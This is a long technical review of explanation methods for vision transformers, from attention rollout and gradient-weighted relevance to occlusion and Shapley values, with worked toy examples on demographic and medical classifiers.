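Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the mixed weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow between the class token and each patch. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, attention flow gives the face 0.65 and the hair 0.75. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which may be why image studies mostly use rollout.

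Rollout and flow did well in their first test, on a small text transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The advantage was much smaller on a larger pretrained text model that classified the sentiment of sentences. There, the correlations with a different, gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

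### The case for attention maps

Some medical researchers prefer attention maps because they come from the model's own computation. Sangchocanonta, Pooprasert and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing deep learning models for glaucoma screening with vision transformers*, replaced a convolutional network with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They had needed class activation maps to explain the convolutional network, and a separate procedure computes those maps from that network's internal features. They write that a vision transformer can generate visual explanations "on its own", with less susceptibility to artefacts, citing an earlier comparison on glaucoma. Their attention maps highlighted the rim of the optic disc, where ophthalmologists look for glaucoma.

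Jia, Zhao and Li (2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*) make a more careful version of the argument. They call rollout a native readout because it uses the same matrices that route information to the class token, while a gradient-based map reconstructs importance from outside that route. They tested rollout on a small vision transformer that classified defects on semiconductor wafers. Its pixel rankings were more faithful than those of gradient maps for three other architectures when the team set pixels to zero, but less faithful when they blurred pixels instead.

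Attention maps are also quick to compute. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) reports that rollout took about 0.01 seconds per image on a Base model, compared with 0.09 and 0.18 seconds for two methods that propagate relevance backwards through the network.

The argument from the forward pass holds for the attention weights themselves, because information from the image can reach the class token in a standard vision transformer only through attention. But the model produces 144 attention matrices (12 heads in 12 layers), and a person has to decide which to use and how to combine them. Jia and colleagues concede that the model never performs rollout's averaging and multiplication. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, and warns that it does not track exactly how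 the tokens change.

Results on medical images are mixed. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) evaluated attention maps on images of polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone fractures and implants, and concluded that the maps' usefulness was "context-dependent and may be limited".

### Is attention an explanation?

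The dispute began with text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, tested attention weights in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. It compared the weight on each word with two other measures of the word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on leaving the word out. It also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the attention weights did not correlate consistently with either measure, and many alternative weightings gave similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that a heatmap can hardly be the reason for a prediction if a very different heatmap is compatible with the same prediction.

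In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the assumption that an explanation must be the only one, and proposed a simple diagnostic network as a further test of the attention weights. Ayyar and colleagues cite a later compromise, that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one. They add that an attention map should also be plausible, meaning it agrees with human intuition, and that a map can be useful to people even if it is not strictly faithful.

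A plausible explanation may be enough for some purposes, but it does not help in a search for shortcuts. Someone who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on hair is asking how the output would change if the hair changed. A second, equally acceptable explanation that points to the face would leave that question open. Plausibility can even do harm, because if a model relies on the background, a map that highlights the face agrees with human intuition and hides the problem.

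### Why weight is not contribution

Attention weights don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. In the one-layer model with face, hair and background patches, an attention map would colour the face twice as strongly as the hair (60% against 30%), but the hair supplied 1.20 of the logit of 1.5 and the face only 0.30, because the hair's value vector was eight times as long.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that in trained transformers, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high weights. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

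This also explains why shuffling the weights sometimes changes nothing, since the effect depends on how much the value vectors differ. If the face and the hair had the same value vector, swapping their weights would leave the output unchanged. With their actual vectors, the swap would raise the logit from 1.5 to 0.15 + 2.40 = 2.55.

One fix is to measure the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed for text transformers. In the one-layer model, these lengths are 0.30 for the face, 1.20 for the hair and 1.00 for the background. The hair now correctly ranks above the face, but the background is a close second even though its lighting has no effect on the prediction. The length measures how much a patch adds to the class token, and the classifier may use only part of that. Here the map shows that the model encodes the lighting,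 which is easy to mistake for evidence that the prediction relies on it.

For a diffuse cue the weights are even less informative. Suppose that the exposure of an X-ray adds the same vector u to the value vector of every patch. Because the attention weights sum to one (leaving aside the small share on the class token itself), the class token receives

Σ_j A_j (v_j + u) = Σ_j A_j v_j + u

It gets all of u however the weights are distributed, so the model could base its whole prediction on exposure while the attention map highlights the heart, the shoulder or an empty corner. Exposure may also alter the weights themselves, but a single map would not show this.

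### What rollout leaves out

Rollout includes the earlier layers but has the same problem with value vectors, and it ignores the feed-forward network that processes each token after attention. Its equal mix of old and new content is also a guess. Raghu and colleagues found opposite patterns for the class token and the patch tokens, so no fixed ratio fits both.

This error adds up over many layers. If attention were spread evenly over all 197 tokens in each of 12 layers, rollout would attribute about 0.53% of a final patch token to its own patch and 0.51% to each other patch. Real attention is less even, but such a result is hard to reconcile with the finding that patch tokens in the last layer still resemble their own patch most.

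Averaging over heads loses information in another way. If one of 12 heads puts 60% of its attention weight on an annotation printed on an X-ray and the others put none there, the average weight is 5%. The annotation's effect on the prediction depends on how the model uses that head's output, which the average doesn't measure.

Rollout and last-layer attention maps do not use the classifier, so they are the same for every class. In a sex predictor, they therefore cannot show whether a cue raises or lowers the probability of "female". Suppose that short hair has the value vector (−4, 0) in the one-layer model, where long hair has (4, 0). With the same attention weights, the attention map is unchanged, but the logit becomes 0.30 − 1.20 = −0.90 and the probability of "female" drops from 0.82 to 0.29.

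The problem is worse for frozen models. If researchers freeze a transformer such as RETFound and train one classifier on its class token to predict sex and another to detect a disease, both classifiers have the same attention map for any given image. The map therefore cannot distinguish what one classifier relies on from what the other relies on. Researchers usually make such maps specific to a class by weighting the attention by gradients, but this does not necessarily make them sharper. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that rollout with gradients gave more scattered maps of blood cells and breast ultrasound images than a class activation method did.

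### Bright spots on empty patches

The weights can also peak on patches that contain almost nothing. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, often in plain background. The tokens at these spots had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, they made up 2.37% of the patch tokens and first stood out around layer 15 of 40. They occurred on patches that looked very much like their neighbours.

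Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what these high-norm tokens contained. Classifiers recovered a patch's position in the image in 22.8% of cases from a high-norm token, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But they identified an aircraft's type with 79.1% accuracy from a high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content, discards what is in them and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

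They saw the same spots in a model trained on captions (OpenCLIP) and one trained on category labels (DeiT-III), but not in the original DINO. Among DINOv2 models, only the larger ones had them. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments and found high-norm tokens in small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models as well. In one large DINOv2 model, they also found patches that drew heavy attention without having a high norm, so checking norms does not catch every such spot. The cause is still unknown. The glaucoma study used a small DeiT, trained with an earlier version of the DeiT-III method, so it would be worth checking its attention maps for artefacts before assuming that they are less prone to them.

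These spots are easy to mistake for a shortcut. The plain patches are in the black surround of a retinal photograph and the dark area beside the body in a chest X-ray, and they may be on the wall behind the person in a portrait. Real shortcuts, such as a hospital's marker or the way a clinic frames its images, can be in the same places. If a sex predictor's attention map highlights a corner, the model may be relying on something there or storing a summary of the whole face there. None of these studies tested a demographic predictor, so we don't know how often this confusion occurs in practice.

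In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed that the bright spots can be moved to any patch. They traced the high norms in a Base model trained with OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward network. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the spots and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model does rely on the stored information. But accuracy stayed at 71.3% when they moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image.

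However, moving a spot onto a meaningful patch can change the model's prediction. CLIP models misclassify many pictures of objects with a misleading word written on them. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the words, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as low as when they painted over the words. A patch token that takes on this storage role loses its own content, so the brightest patch in an attention map may be one whose pixels the model has largely discarded.

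Researchers can check a suspicious spot in an attention map by replacing the patch with an equally plain one from another image. If the output stays the same, the model does not rely on the differences between the two patches, however bright the spot is.

### Repairs and their gains

Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by adding a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The model stores global information in the registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappear. One register was enough to clean the maps, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This method requires retraining the model, so Jiang and colleagues' extra token is more practical for existing models.

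They measured the improvement by using the attention map to separate the object from its background and comparing the result with a hand-drawn outline. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by their combined area. The extra token raised it from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP and from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. A DINOv2 model trained with registers scored only 33.9%, although its maps look cleaner. Maps score well when they cover the object, so a correct map would score badly if the model relied on the background.

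Other repairs change how layers and heads are combined. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that multiplying through the layers can make the maps from some refined versions of rollout fade to almost nothing. On one Base model, such a version did worse than a random map. They skipped the first half of the layers and added up the maps from the rest, which improved several methods on vision transformers for photographs and bone X-rays. The method that improved most traces the contributions of whole layers, so it uses much more than attention weights.

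Ayyar and colleagues used only attention weights but filtered them within each head. They rolled out each head separately, kept only values well above that head's average, and added up what remained, giving more influence to heads with strong peaks. They graded the maps by removing pixels from the most to the least highlighted and recording the model's average confidence, so a lower score is better. On photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering lowered this deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 and raised an insertion score, for which higher is better, from 0.848 to 0.867. On a second dataset, of everyday scenes with several objects, the scores hardly changed (deletion from 0.324 to 0.323, insertion from 0.517 to 0.518).

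These gains are small, and the method depends on the arbitrary numbering of heads. It multiplies each head's attention by that of the same-numbered head in the next layer, although each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads. Renumbering the heads in one layer could therefore change the map without changing any prediction. Also multiplying each attention weight by its gradient for the class in question produced a larger gain on the building photographs, lowering the deletion score to 0.282.

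## What do gradient and relevance maps show, and what do they miss?

Unlike attention maps, which leave out the classifier, gradient and relevance methods start from the classifier's output and work backwards through the network to the image. They produce a separate map for each class, and many give each patch or pixel a positive or negative score. But they do not all measure the same thing. For the one-layer model with face, hair and background patches, the face is the brightest patch in one gradient map but has a negative score in another, though neither map contains an error.

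### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

The plain gradient is the slope of the class score S with respect to each input value:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the gradient as a measure of how much the score would change if an input value changed slightly. In the one-layer model, the logit is Σ_j A_j v_j, where v_j is the first coordinate of patch j's value vector. With the attention weights held fixed, the slope with respect to v_j is the weight A_j, which is 0.6 for the face, 0.3 for the hair and 0.1 for the background. A small increase in the face's value would therefore move the logit more than the same increase in the hair's, even though the hair contributes four times as much as the face to the current logit.

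To get from sensitivity to contribution, researchers multiply the gradient by the input element by element, written x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the score. In the one-layer model with fixed attention weights, the products are 0.30, 1.20 and 0, which are the true contributions.

Because networks are not linear, the slope at the photograph can be zero even though a feature matters, a problem called saturation. Suppose that a sex predictor's score for "female" rises by 0.12 for each centimetre of hair up to 10 cm and stays flat after that. For a person with 30 cm of hair, the slope is zero. Adebayo and colleagues list saturation among the problems that multiplying the slope by the input can address, but 30 × 0 is still zero, so the multiplication can help only where the slope is small but not zero.

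Integrated gradients solve the problem by adding up slopes along a path. The path starts at a baseline z, an input meant to represent the absence of the feature, and runs in a straight line to the actual image x. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, derive the method from the fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule:

S(x) − S(z) = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) S(z + t(x − z)) dt = Σ_i (x_i − z_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i dt

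Each term of the last sum is one pixel's score. The scores always add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. For the person with 30 cm of hair and a baseline of no hair, the slope is 0.12 for a third of the path and zero for the rest, so the hair's score is 30 × 0.12 / 3 = 1.2.

With a baseline of 10 cm, however, the same hair would get a score of 20 × 0 = 0. The baseline determines what the input is compared with, and for photographs there is no obvious "no information" image to use. With a black image, which is a common choice, (x_i − z_i) is zero for every black pixel, so black hair gets no score however much the model relies on its darkness. The dark surround of a retinal photograph disappears from the map for the same reason.

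Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. The averaged map is easier to read, but it describes the model's average behaviour near the image rather than at the image itself.

### Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention

Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks, to show which areas of the last feature maps support a particular class. On a vision transformer, the coordinates of the patch tokens take the place of the feature maps. If z_ik is coordinate k of patch token i and there are N patches, Grad-CAM computes one weight per coordinate and then one score per patch:

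w_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∂S/∂z_ik

score_i = max(0, Σ_k w_k z_ik)

The patch tokens must come from before the last attention step. If a classifier uses only the class token, the final layer's output patch tokens don't affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all patches, so it loses information about how much the class token attends to each one. If we treat the one-layer model's value vectors as patch tokens, the weight of the first coordinate is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33, and Grad-CAM gives the face 0.17, the hair 1.33 and the background 0. This ranks the patches correctly but reduces the face's share from 20% to 11%.

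Chefer and colleagues designed a method for transformers that keeps the attention weights. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, explain that it addresses two problems of attention maps: heads differ in how much they matter, and the map has to combine many layers. For each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads:

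Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

It then accumulates the layers, starting with the identity matrix R = I:

R ← R + Ā · R

The first R on the right is what the residual connection carries forward, and Ā · R is what attention adds. The map is the class token's row of the final R. The method resembles rollout, but it uses the gradient to weight each head by its effect on the chosen class.

In the one-layer model, the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weight A_j is v_j, so gradient times attention gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.3 × 4 = 1.20 and 0.1 × 0 = 0. These products rank the patches correctly, unlike the attention weights and the lengths of the weighted vectors.

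Setting negative products to zero causes a different error. Short hair, with the value vector (−4, 0), contributes −1.20 to the logit for "female". The map for "female" scores it zero and shows only the face, although the hair turned the prediction to "male". Finding the reason requires computing the map for "male" too, where the hair scores 1.20. The rule also prevents opposite contributions from different heads from cancelling out. If a patch contributes +1 through one head and −1 through another, it has no net effect but still scores 0.5.

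An experiment by Chefer and colleagues gives indirect evidence that these maps track something the model relies on. They fine-tuned transformers to have less relevance on the background and more on the object. A Base vision transformer's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 81.5% to 80.3%. But most of the gain did not depend on the gradients, since fine-tuning with last-layer attention instead raised accuracy on the same photographs to 21.7%, and with rollout to 23.4%. The gradients mattered more for a DeiT model, whose accuracy rose from 12.9% to 17.2% with them and to no more than 15.4% without them.

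The same work shows that searching for decisive pixels with gradients can mislead. For four photographs and five labels picked at random, Chefer and colleagues found a sparse set of pixels that made the transformer predict the random label with more than 90% confidence, although it never predicted that label on the full photograph. This is a further reason to be cautious about the finding that eyes, cheeks and lips were enough for a small convolutional network to predict "female".

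Later methods change one step or another. Barkan and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the attention matrices, with ten steps from a baseline of zero attention. A working model can never be in that state, because its attention weights always sum to one. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, object that earlier methods treat residual connections by a fixed rule. Their method, GradSkip, estimates for each layer how much relevance should pass through attention and how much along the residual connection. The attention path's share is

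β = |g · O_l| / (|g · O_l| + |g · O_(l−1)|)

summed over tokens and coordinates, where O_l is the layer's output, O_(l−1) the previous layer's and g the rescaled gradient. If the output already includes the residual connection, a layer that changes nothing still gets β = 0.5, when the correct share would be 0. GradSkip is therefore more flexible than a fixed half-and-half mix, but it can reproduce that mix in exactly the case where it is most wrong.

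### Two gradients, two questions

Gradient times attention treats each attention weight as if it could change alone. In the model, the weights come from a softmax over the query-key scores s_j, and a patch can gain weight only if others lose it. The gradient with respect to these scores takes the competition into account:

∂S/∂s_j = A_j (v_j − S)

For the face this is 0.6 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.60, for the hair 0.3 × (4 − 1.5) = 0.75, and for the background 0.1 × (0 − 1.5) = −0.15. Attending more to the face would lower the logit because it would shift weight away from the hair, which supports "female" more strongly.

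The face thus contributes +0.30 to the logit, even though more attention to it would reduce the logit. These are compatible because the +0.30 is the face's part of the current logit, not the effect of changing how much attention the face receives.

A gradient taken all the way back to the pixels mixes the two. Suppose that the scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that multiplying a patch's content by some factor multiplies both its value and its score by that factor. Input times gradient for the whole patch is then the contribution through the value plus the effect through the score, s_j × ∂S/∂s_j:

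| Measure | Face | Hair | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × attention | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Gradient for the score before the softmax | −0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Input × gradient for the whole patch | −0.78 | 2.02 | 0 |

The last row does not add up to the logit of 1.5. A user who sees the face coloured as negative evidence might wrongly conclude that it pushes the model's prediction towards male.

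### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the logit, starting from the output. Each layer distributes the relevance it receives among its inputs according to fixed rules. For example, if a sum a + b has relevance R, a receives R × a/(a + b). In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) name two principles behind these rules: total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer (conservation), and the computation should avoid the numerical instability of raw gradients.

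Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the weights and the values. For a product ab, input times gradient gives a × b to each factor and so counts the product twice. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. It also has a rule for the softmax. A first-order expansion, the usual source of LRP rules, gives score s_i the relevance

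s_i × (R_i − A_i Σ_j R_j)

where R_i is the relevance of attention weight A_i. In the one-layer model, half of each contribution goes to the values (0.15, 0.60 and 0) and half to the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the face's score 1.79 × (0.15 − 0.6 × 0.75) = −0.54 and the hair's 1.10 × (0.60 − 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.41. A score is itself a product of query and key, so the patch receives half of that. The face ends up with 0.15 − 0.27 = −0.12 and the hair with 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. Halving has made the face's misleading negative score much smaller without removing it. The query and the constant term of the expansion account for the rest of the logit.

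Bakish and colleagues found that earlier LRP methods also omit the relevance of position embeddings at the input. If a patch's content and its position embedding add 3 and 1 to a coordinate of the patch token, and that coordinate has a relevance of 2, the content should get 1.5 and the position 0.5, but the earlier methods leave the position's 0.5 out of the map. This matters most for shortcuts defined by position, such as the white squares whose location revealed the class. Bakish and colleagues add the missing share and report better results than AttnLRP on DeiT models. In some cases, the position's share alone did better than established methods. This is surprising because a map of that share leaves out the patches' own content, although the relevance of a position does vary from image to image.

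### Separating the two effects

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split the gradient itself. They write each layer as a matrix L(X) that depends on the input X and then multiplies it, plus a constant. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change of L with X) applied to X

For attention, the first part treats the attention weights as fixed, and the second part describes how they would change with the image. DAVE discards the second part because it can magnify small disturbances. On the one-layer model, this step recovers 0.30, 1.20 and 0.

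The remaining map still shows a grid, because every patch passes through the same learned linear projection and similar patterns recur at the patch borders. DAVE therefore creates several versions of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees either way and with slight noise added. It computes a map for each version, rotates the maps back and averages them. The grid doesn't rotate with the image, so it sits at a different angle in each map once the maps are rotated back, and averaging blurs it. Wróbel and colleagues use 50 versions per image. They also report that AttnLRP maps changed noticeably when they rotated an image by 5 degrees and shifted it slightly.

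They tested how often the brightest point of a map lay inside the labelled object on ImageNet. The figures are percentages for three Base models, the last of them self-supervised:

| Method | Supervised ViT | DeiT-III | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer's earlier LRP method | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
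| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

AttnLRP scores 21 points lower on DINO than on the supervised model, so a method's results on one kind of pretraining are a poor guide to its results on another. Another score is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's box. Chefer's method beat DAVE on this score for the supervised model (80.8% against 78.6%). Both scores, like the overlap scores for attention maps, are based on the assumption that the model relies on the object.

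DAVE can also discard part of what the model relies on. Suppose someone hangs a bright poster behind the person in the photograph and the background's attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The background's value still adds nothing to the logit, but the face and hair now share 0.5 of the attention instead of 0.9. The logit falls from 1.5 to 0.83 and the probability of "female" from 0.82 to 0.70. The model therefore relies on the background, yet a map with fixed attention weights gives the background a score of zero in both photographs. Averaging over slightly altered images recovers only effects that small alterations can trigger.

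DAVE's averaging may also remove real cues. Networks can predict race from the fine detail in an X-ray alone, and added noise and rotation might erase that signal. Nobody seems to have tried DAVE on a model that predicts demographics.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even a correct map shows only which parts of the image influenced the prediction. A hair patch contains length, colour and texture, and its score of 1.20 is the sum of their unknown individual contributions.

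Gradient maps can look the same for two classifiers that use a feature in nearly opposite ways. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) shows this with two classifiers of celebrity photographs, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". The classifiers share a network, whose architecture the paper does not name, and differ only in the weights of the last layer. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass) all highlighted the nose for both. But when the researchers edited faces with an image generator until the "pointy nose" score dropped, the "big nose" score rose by 0.86 times as much on average.

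When the method's edits lowered the score for "male", they also raised the score for "wearing lipstick" by 0.39 times as much. A heatmap that highlighted the mouth could not have shown this link, because lipstick, a moustache and the shape of the lips are all in the same patches. Here too, though, the generator may have changed several features together.

When a cue is diffuse, the locations a map highlights are misleading. Suppose the exposure of a photograph adds 2 to the first coordinate of every value vector in the one-layer model. The contributions become 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for the face, 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the hair and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the background. Exposure supplies 2.0 of the total of 3.5, more than the 1.5 that comes from the face and hair themselves. But the map still highlights the face and hair, much as it would for a model that ignored exposure.

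An area that a map highlights may contain no evidence about the label. For example, a model might predict sex from X-rays in which the brightness of the bone reflects both bone density and exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner reflects only exposure. A good model could subtract the corner's brightness from the bone's to get a cleaner measure of density. The gradient map would correctly highlight the corner, because the model relies on it. But if exposure is the same on average for men and women, the corner alone cannot predict sex, and it would be a mistake to call it a shortcut.

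### Does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed that any such method should at least produce a different map when the network changes completely. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In their second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. They used an Inception v3, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, but no transformers.

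Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps looked almost the same for a trained network and a random one. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Results for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on the measure. The signs of their scores lost all relation to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of a bird remained visible as many more layers were randomized, because multiplying by the image copies the image's shape into the map, whatever the gradient is.

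Later work qualified these results. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that LRP and input times gradient preserve the outline on convolutional networks and introduced modified versions that remove it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changes the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, and that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn. It also suggested that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. This would weaken the test, because noise alone could change a map greatly, even if the map had shown nothing about what the trained network learned.

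The randomisation test can reject a method, but a pass does not show that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, since a method that turned the weights into arbitrary patterns would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless took a pass as a sign of this for HiT, a transformer that produces its own patch-level maps, after finding little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The test does reject rollout and last-layer attention at the first step, because neither uses the classifier. To find out whether a map responds to one particular cue, researchers need two models that differ in their reliance on that cue, which they can create by planting shortcuts.

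### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no formula in one large family of methods can overcome these problems. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. If the model can be any member of a moderately rich class, which includes neural networks, attribution scores from such methods can do no better than random guessing at answering a definite question about it, such as whether a prediction relies on a watermark.

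For example, suppose two sex predictors each add a score for hair length to the rest of the logit, and a person has 10 cm of hair. In predictor A, the score rises by 0.12 per centimetre throughout. In predictor B, it rises by 0.20 per centimetre up to 8 cm, reaching 1.6, and then falls by 0.20 per centimetre. Both scores are 1.2 at 10 cm, so with a baseline of no hair, integrated gradients attribute 1.2 to hair in both predictors. But trimming one centimetre would lower A's score to 1.08 and raise B's to 1.4. The attribution gives the total change in score between the baseline and the image, but a flexible model's score can vary in any way between those two points.

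The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. Its values of 0.12 and −0.20 correctly predict the effect of a trim, but not of a larger cut. At 4 cm predictor B's score is 0.8, whereas the gradient at 10 cm would predict a rise to 2.4. The theorem also does not cover the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues, which sets negative products to zero and so breaks both properties. A method outside the theorem can still be wrong, as the example of short hair showed.

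The theorem shows that the methods can fail for some models in a class, but it does not rule out that they work for simpler ones. For a linear model, integrated gradients give the correct answer to both questions about the haircut. However, Bilodeau and colleagues report that the failure also occurs in practice, in trained neural networks on real data.

They also proved that, once the user has stated the question, running the model on many changed inputs can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients. For the two predictors, computing the score at 9 cm and at 4 cm answers both questions about the haircut. The hard part with photographs, as with any edit, is changing only the hair.

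## What does removing patches reveal, and can it grade other explanations?

The simplest way to test a model on changed images is to remove part of the image. If the score for "female" falls when the hair is removed, the hair probably supported that prediction. Researchers use removal to make attribution maps and to grade maps made by other methods. The results of both depend on what replaces the removed patches.

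### From one square to thousands of masks

Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside two methods that hide many areas at once, RISE and LIME. RISE runs the model on thousands of copies of the image, each with a different random mask. A pixel's score is roughly the average class probability over the copies in which it was visible. LIME hides random combinations of larger segments, fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible, and uses each segment's coefficient as its score.

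These methods don't need access to the network's internals, so they work on any architecture, but they are slow. On average across eight networks, RISE took 0.67 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 and occlusion 11, compared with 0.02 for SmoothGrad.

Occlusion also fails when two cues provide the same evidence. Suppose a gender classifier outputs "female" whenever it detects long hair or lipstick. In a photograph with both, hiding either one leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Such redundancy is common in X-rays, where models that predict race did almost as well with one ninth of every image blacked out.

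### Zeroing a patch or dropping its token

A vision transformer can process an image with some tokens left out, so researchers can remove a patch instead of covering it with a grey or black square. They do this by setting the missing patch's query-key scores to a large negative number before the softmax. Its attention weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one.

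In the one-layer model with face, hair and background patches, the two kinds of removal give different results:

| Patch removed | Logit after zeroing its value vector | Logit after dropping its token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Face | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Hair | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Background | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Without the face token, the hair's share of attention rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the logit becomes 0.75 × 4 = 3.0. By the first method the face supports "female", and by the second it counts against it. If S is the original logit, dropping patch j lowers it by

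A_j (v_j − S) / (1 − A_j)

This is the gradient for the score before the softmax, divided by 1 − A_j. It is negative for every patch whose value is below the weighted average S, even if the patch supports the class. Zeroing measures a patch's contribution to the logit, while dropping a token measures whether the patch supports the class more strongly than the rest of the image. Someone who interpreted the result of dropping a token as if it came from zeroing would conclude that the face looks male.

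A patch painted black still has a token with a position embedding, a query and a key, and the model may treat it as dark hair or as the black border of a retinal photograph. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out pixels skews predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the model to use the visible parts. It also makes LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Dropping tokens instead substantially reduced this bias.

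Token dropping also has limits. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from images and measured how much a Base model's predictions changed. Most removal methods worked well when fewer than 25% of the patches were missing. With more missing, predictions drifted under every method, including token dropping, unless the model had been fine-tuned on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, blacking out patches worked about as well as dropping their tokens, so training on incomplete images mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

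### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with redundancy by removing patches in many combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide a profit among players. Here the players are patches, and v(s) is the model's output when only the set s is visible. Imagine the patches appearing one at a time in some order. Each patch gets the change in output at the moment it appears, averaged over all possible orders:

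φ_i = average over orders of [v(earlier patches and i) − v(earlier patches)]

For the classifier that accepts either long hair or lipstick, whichever comes first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

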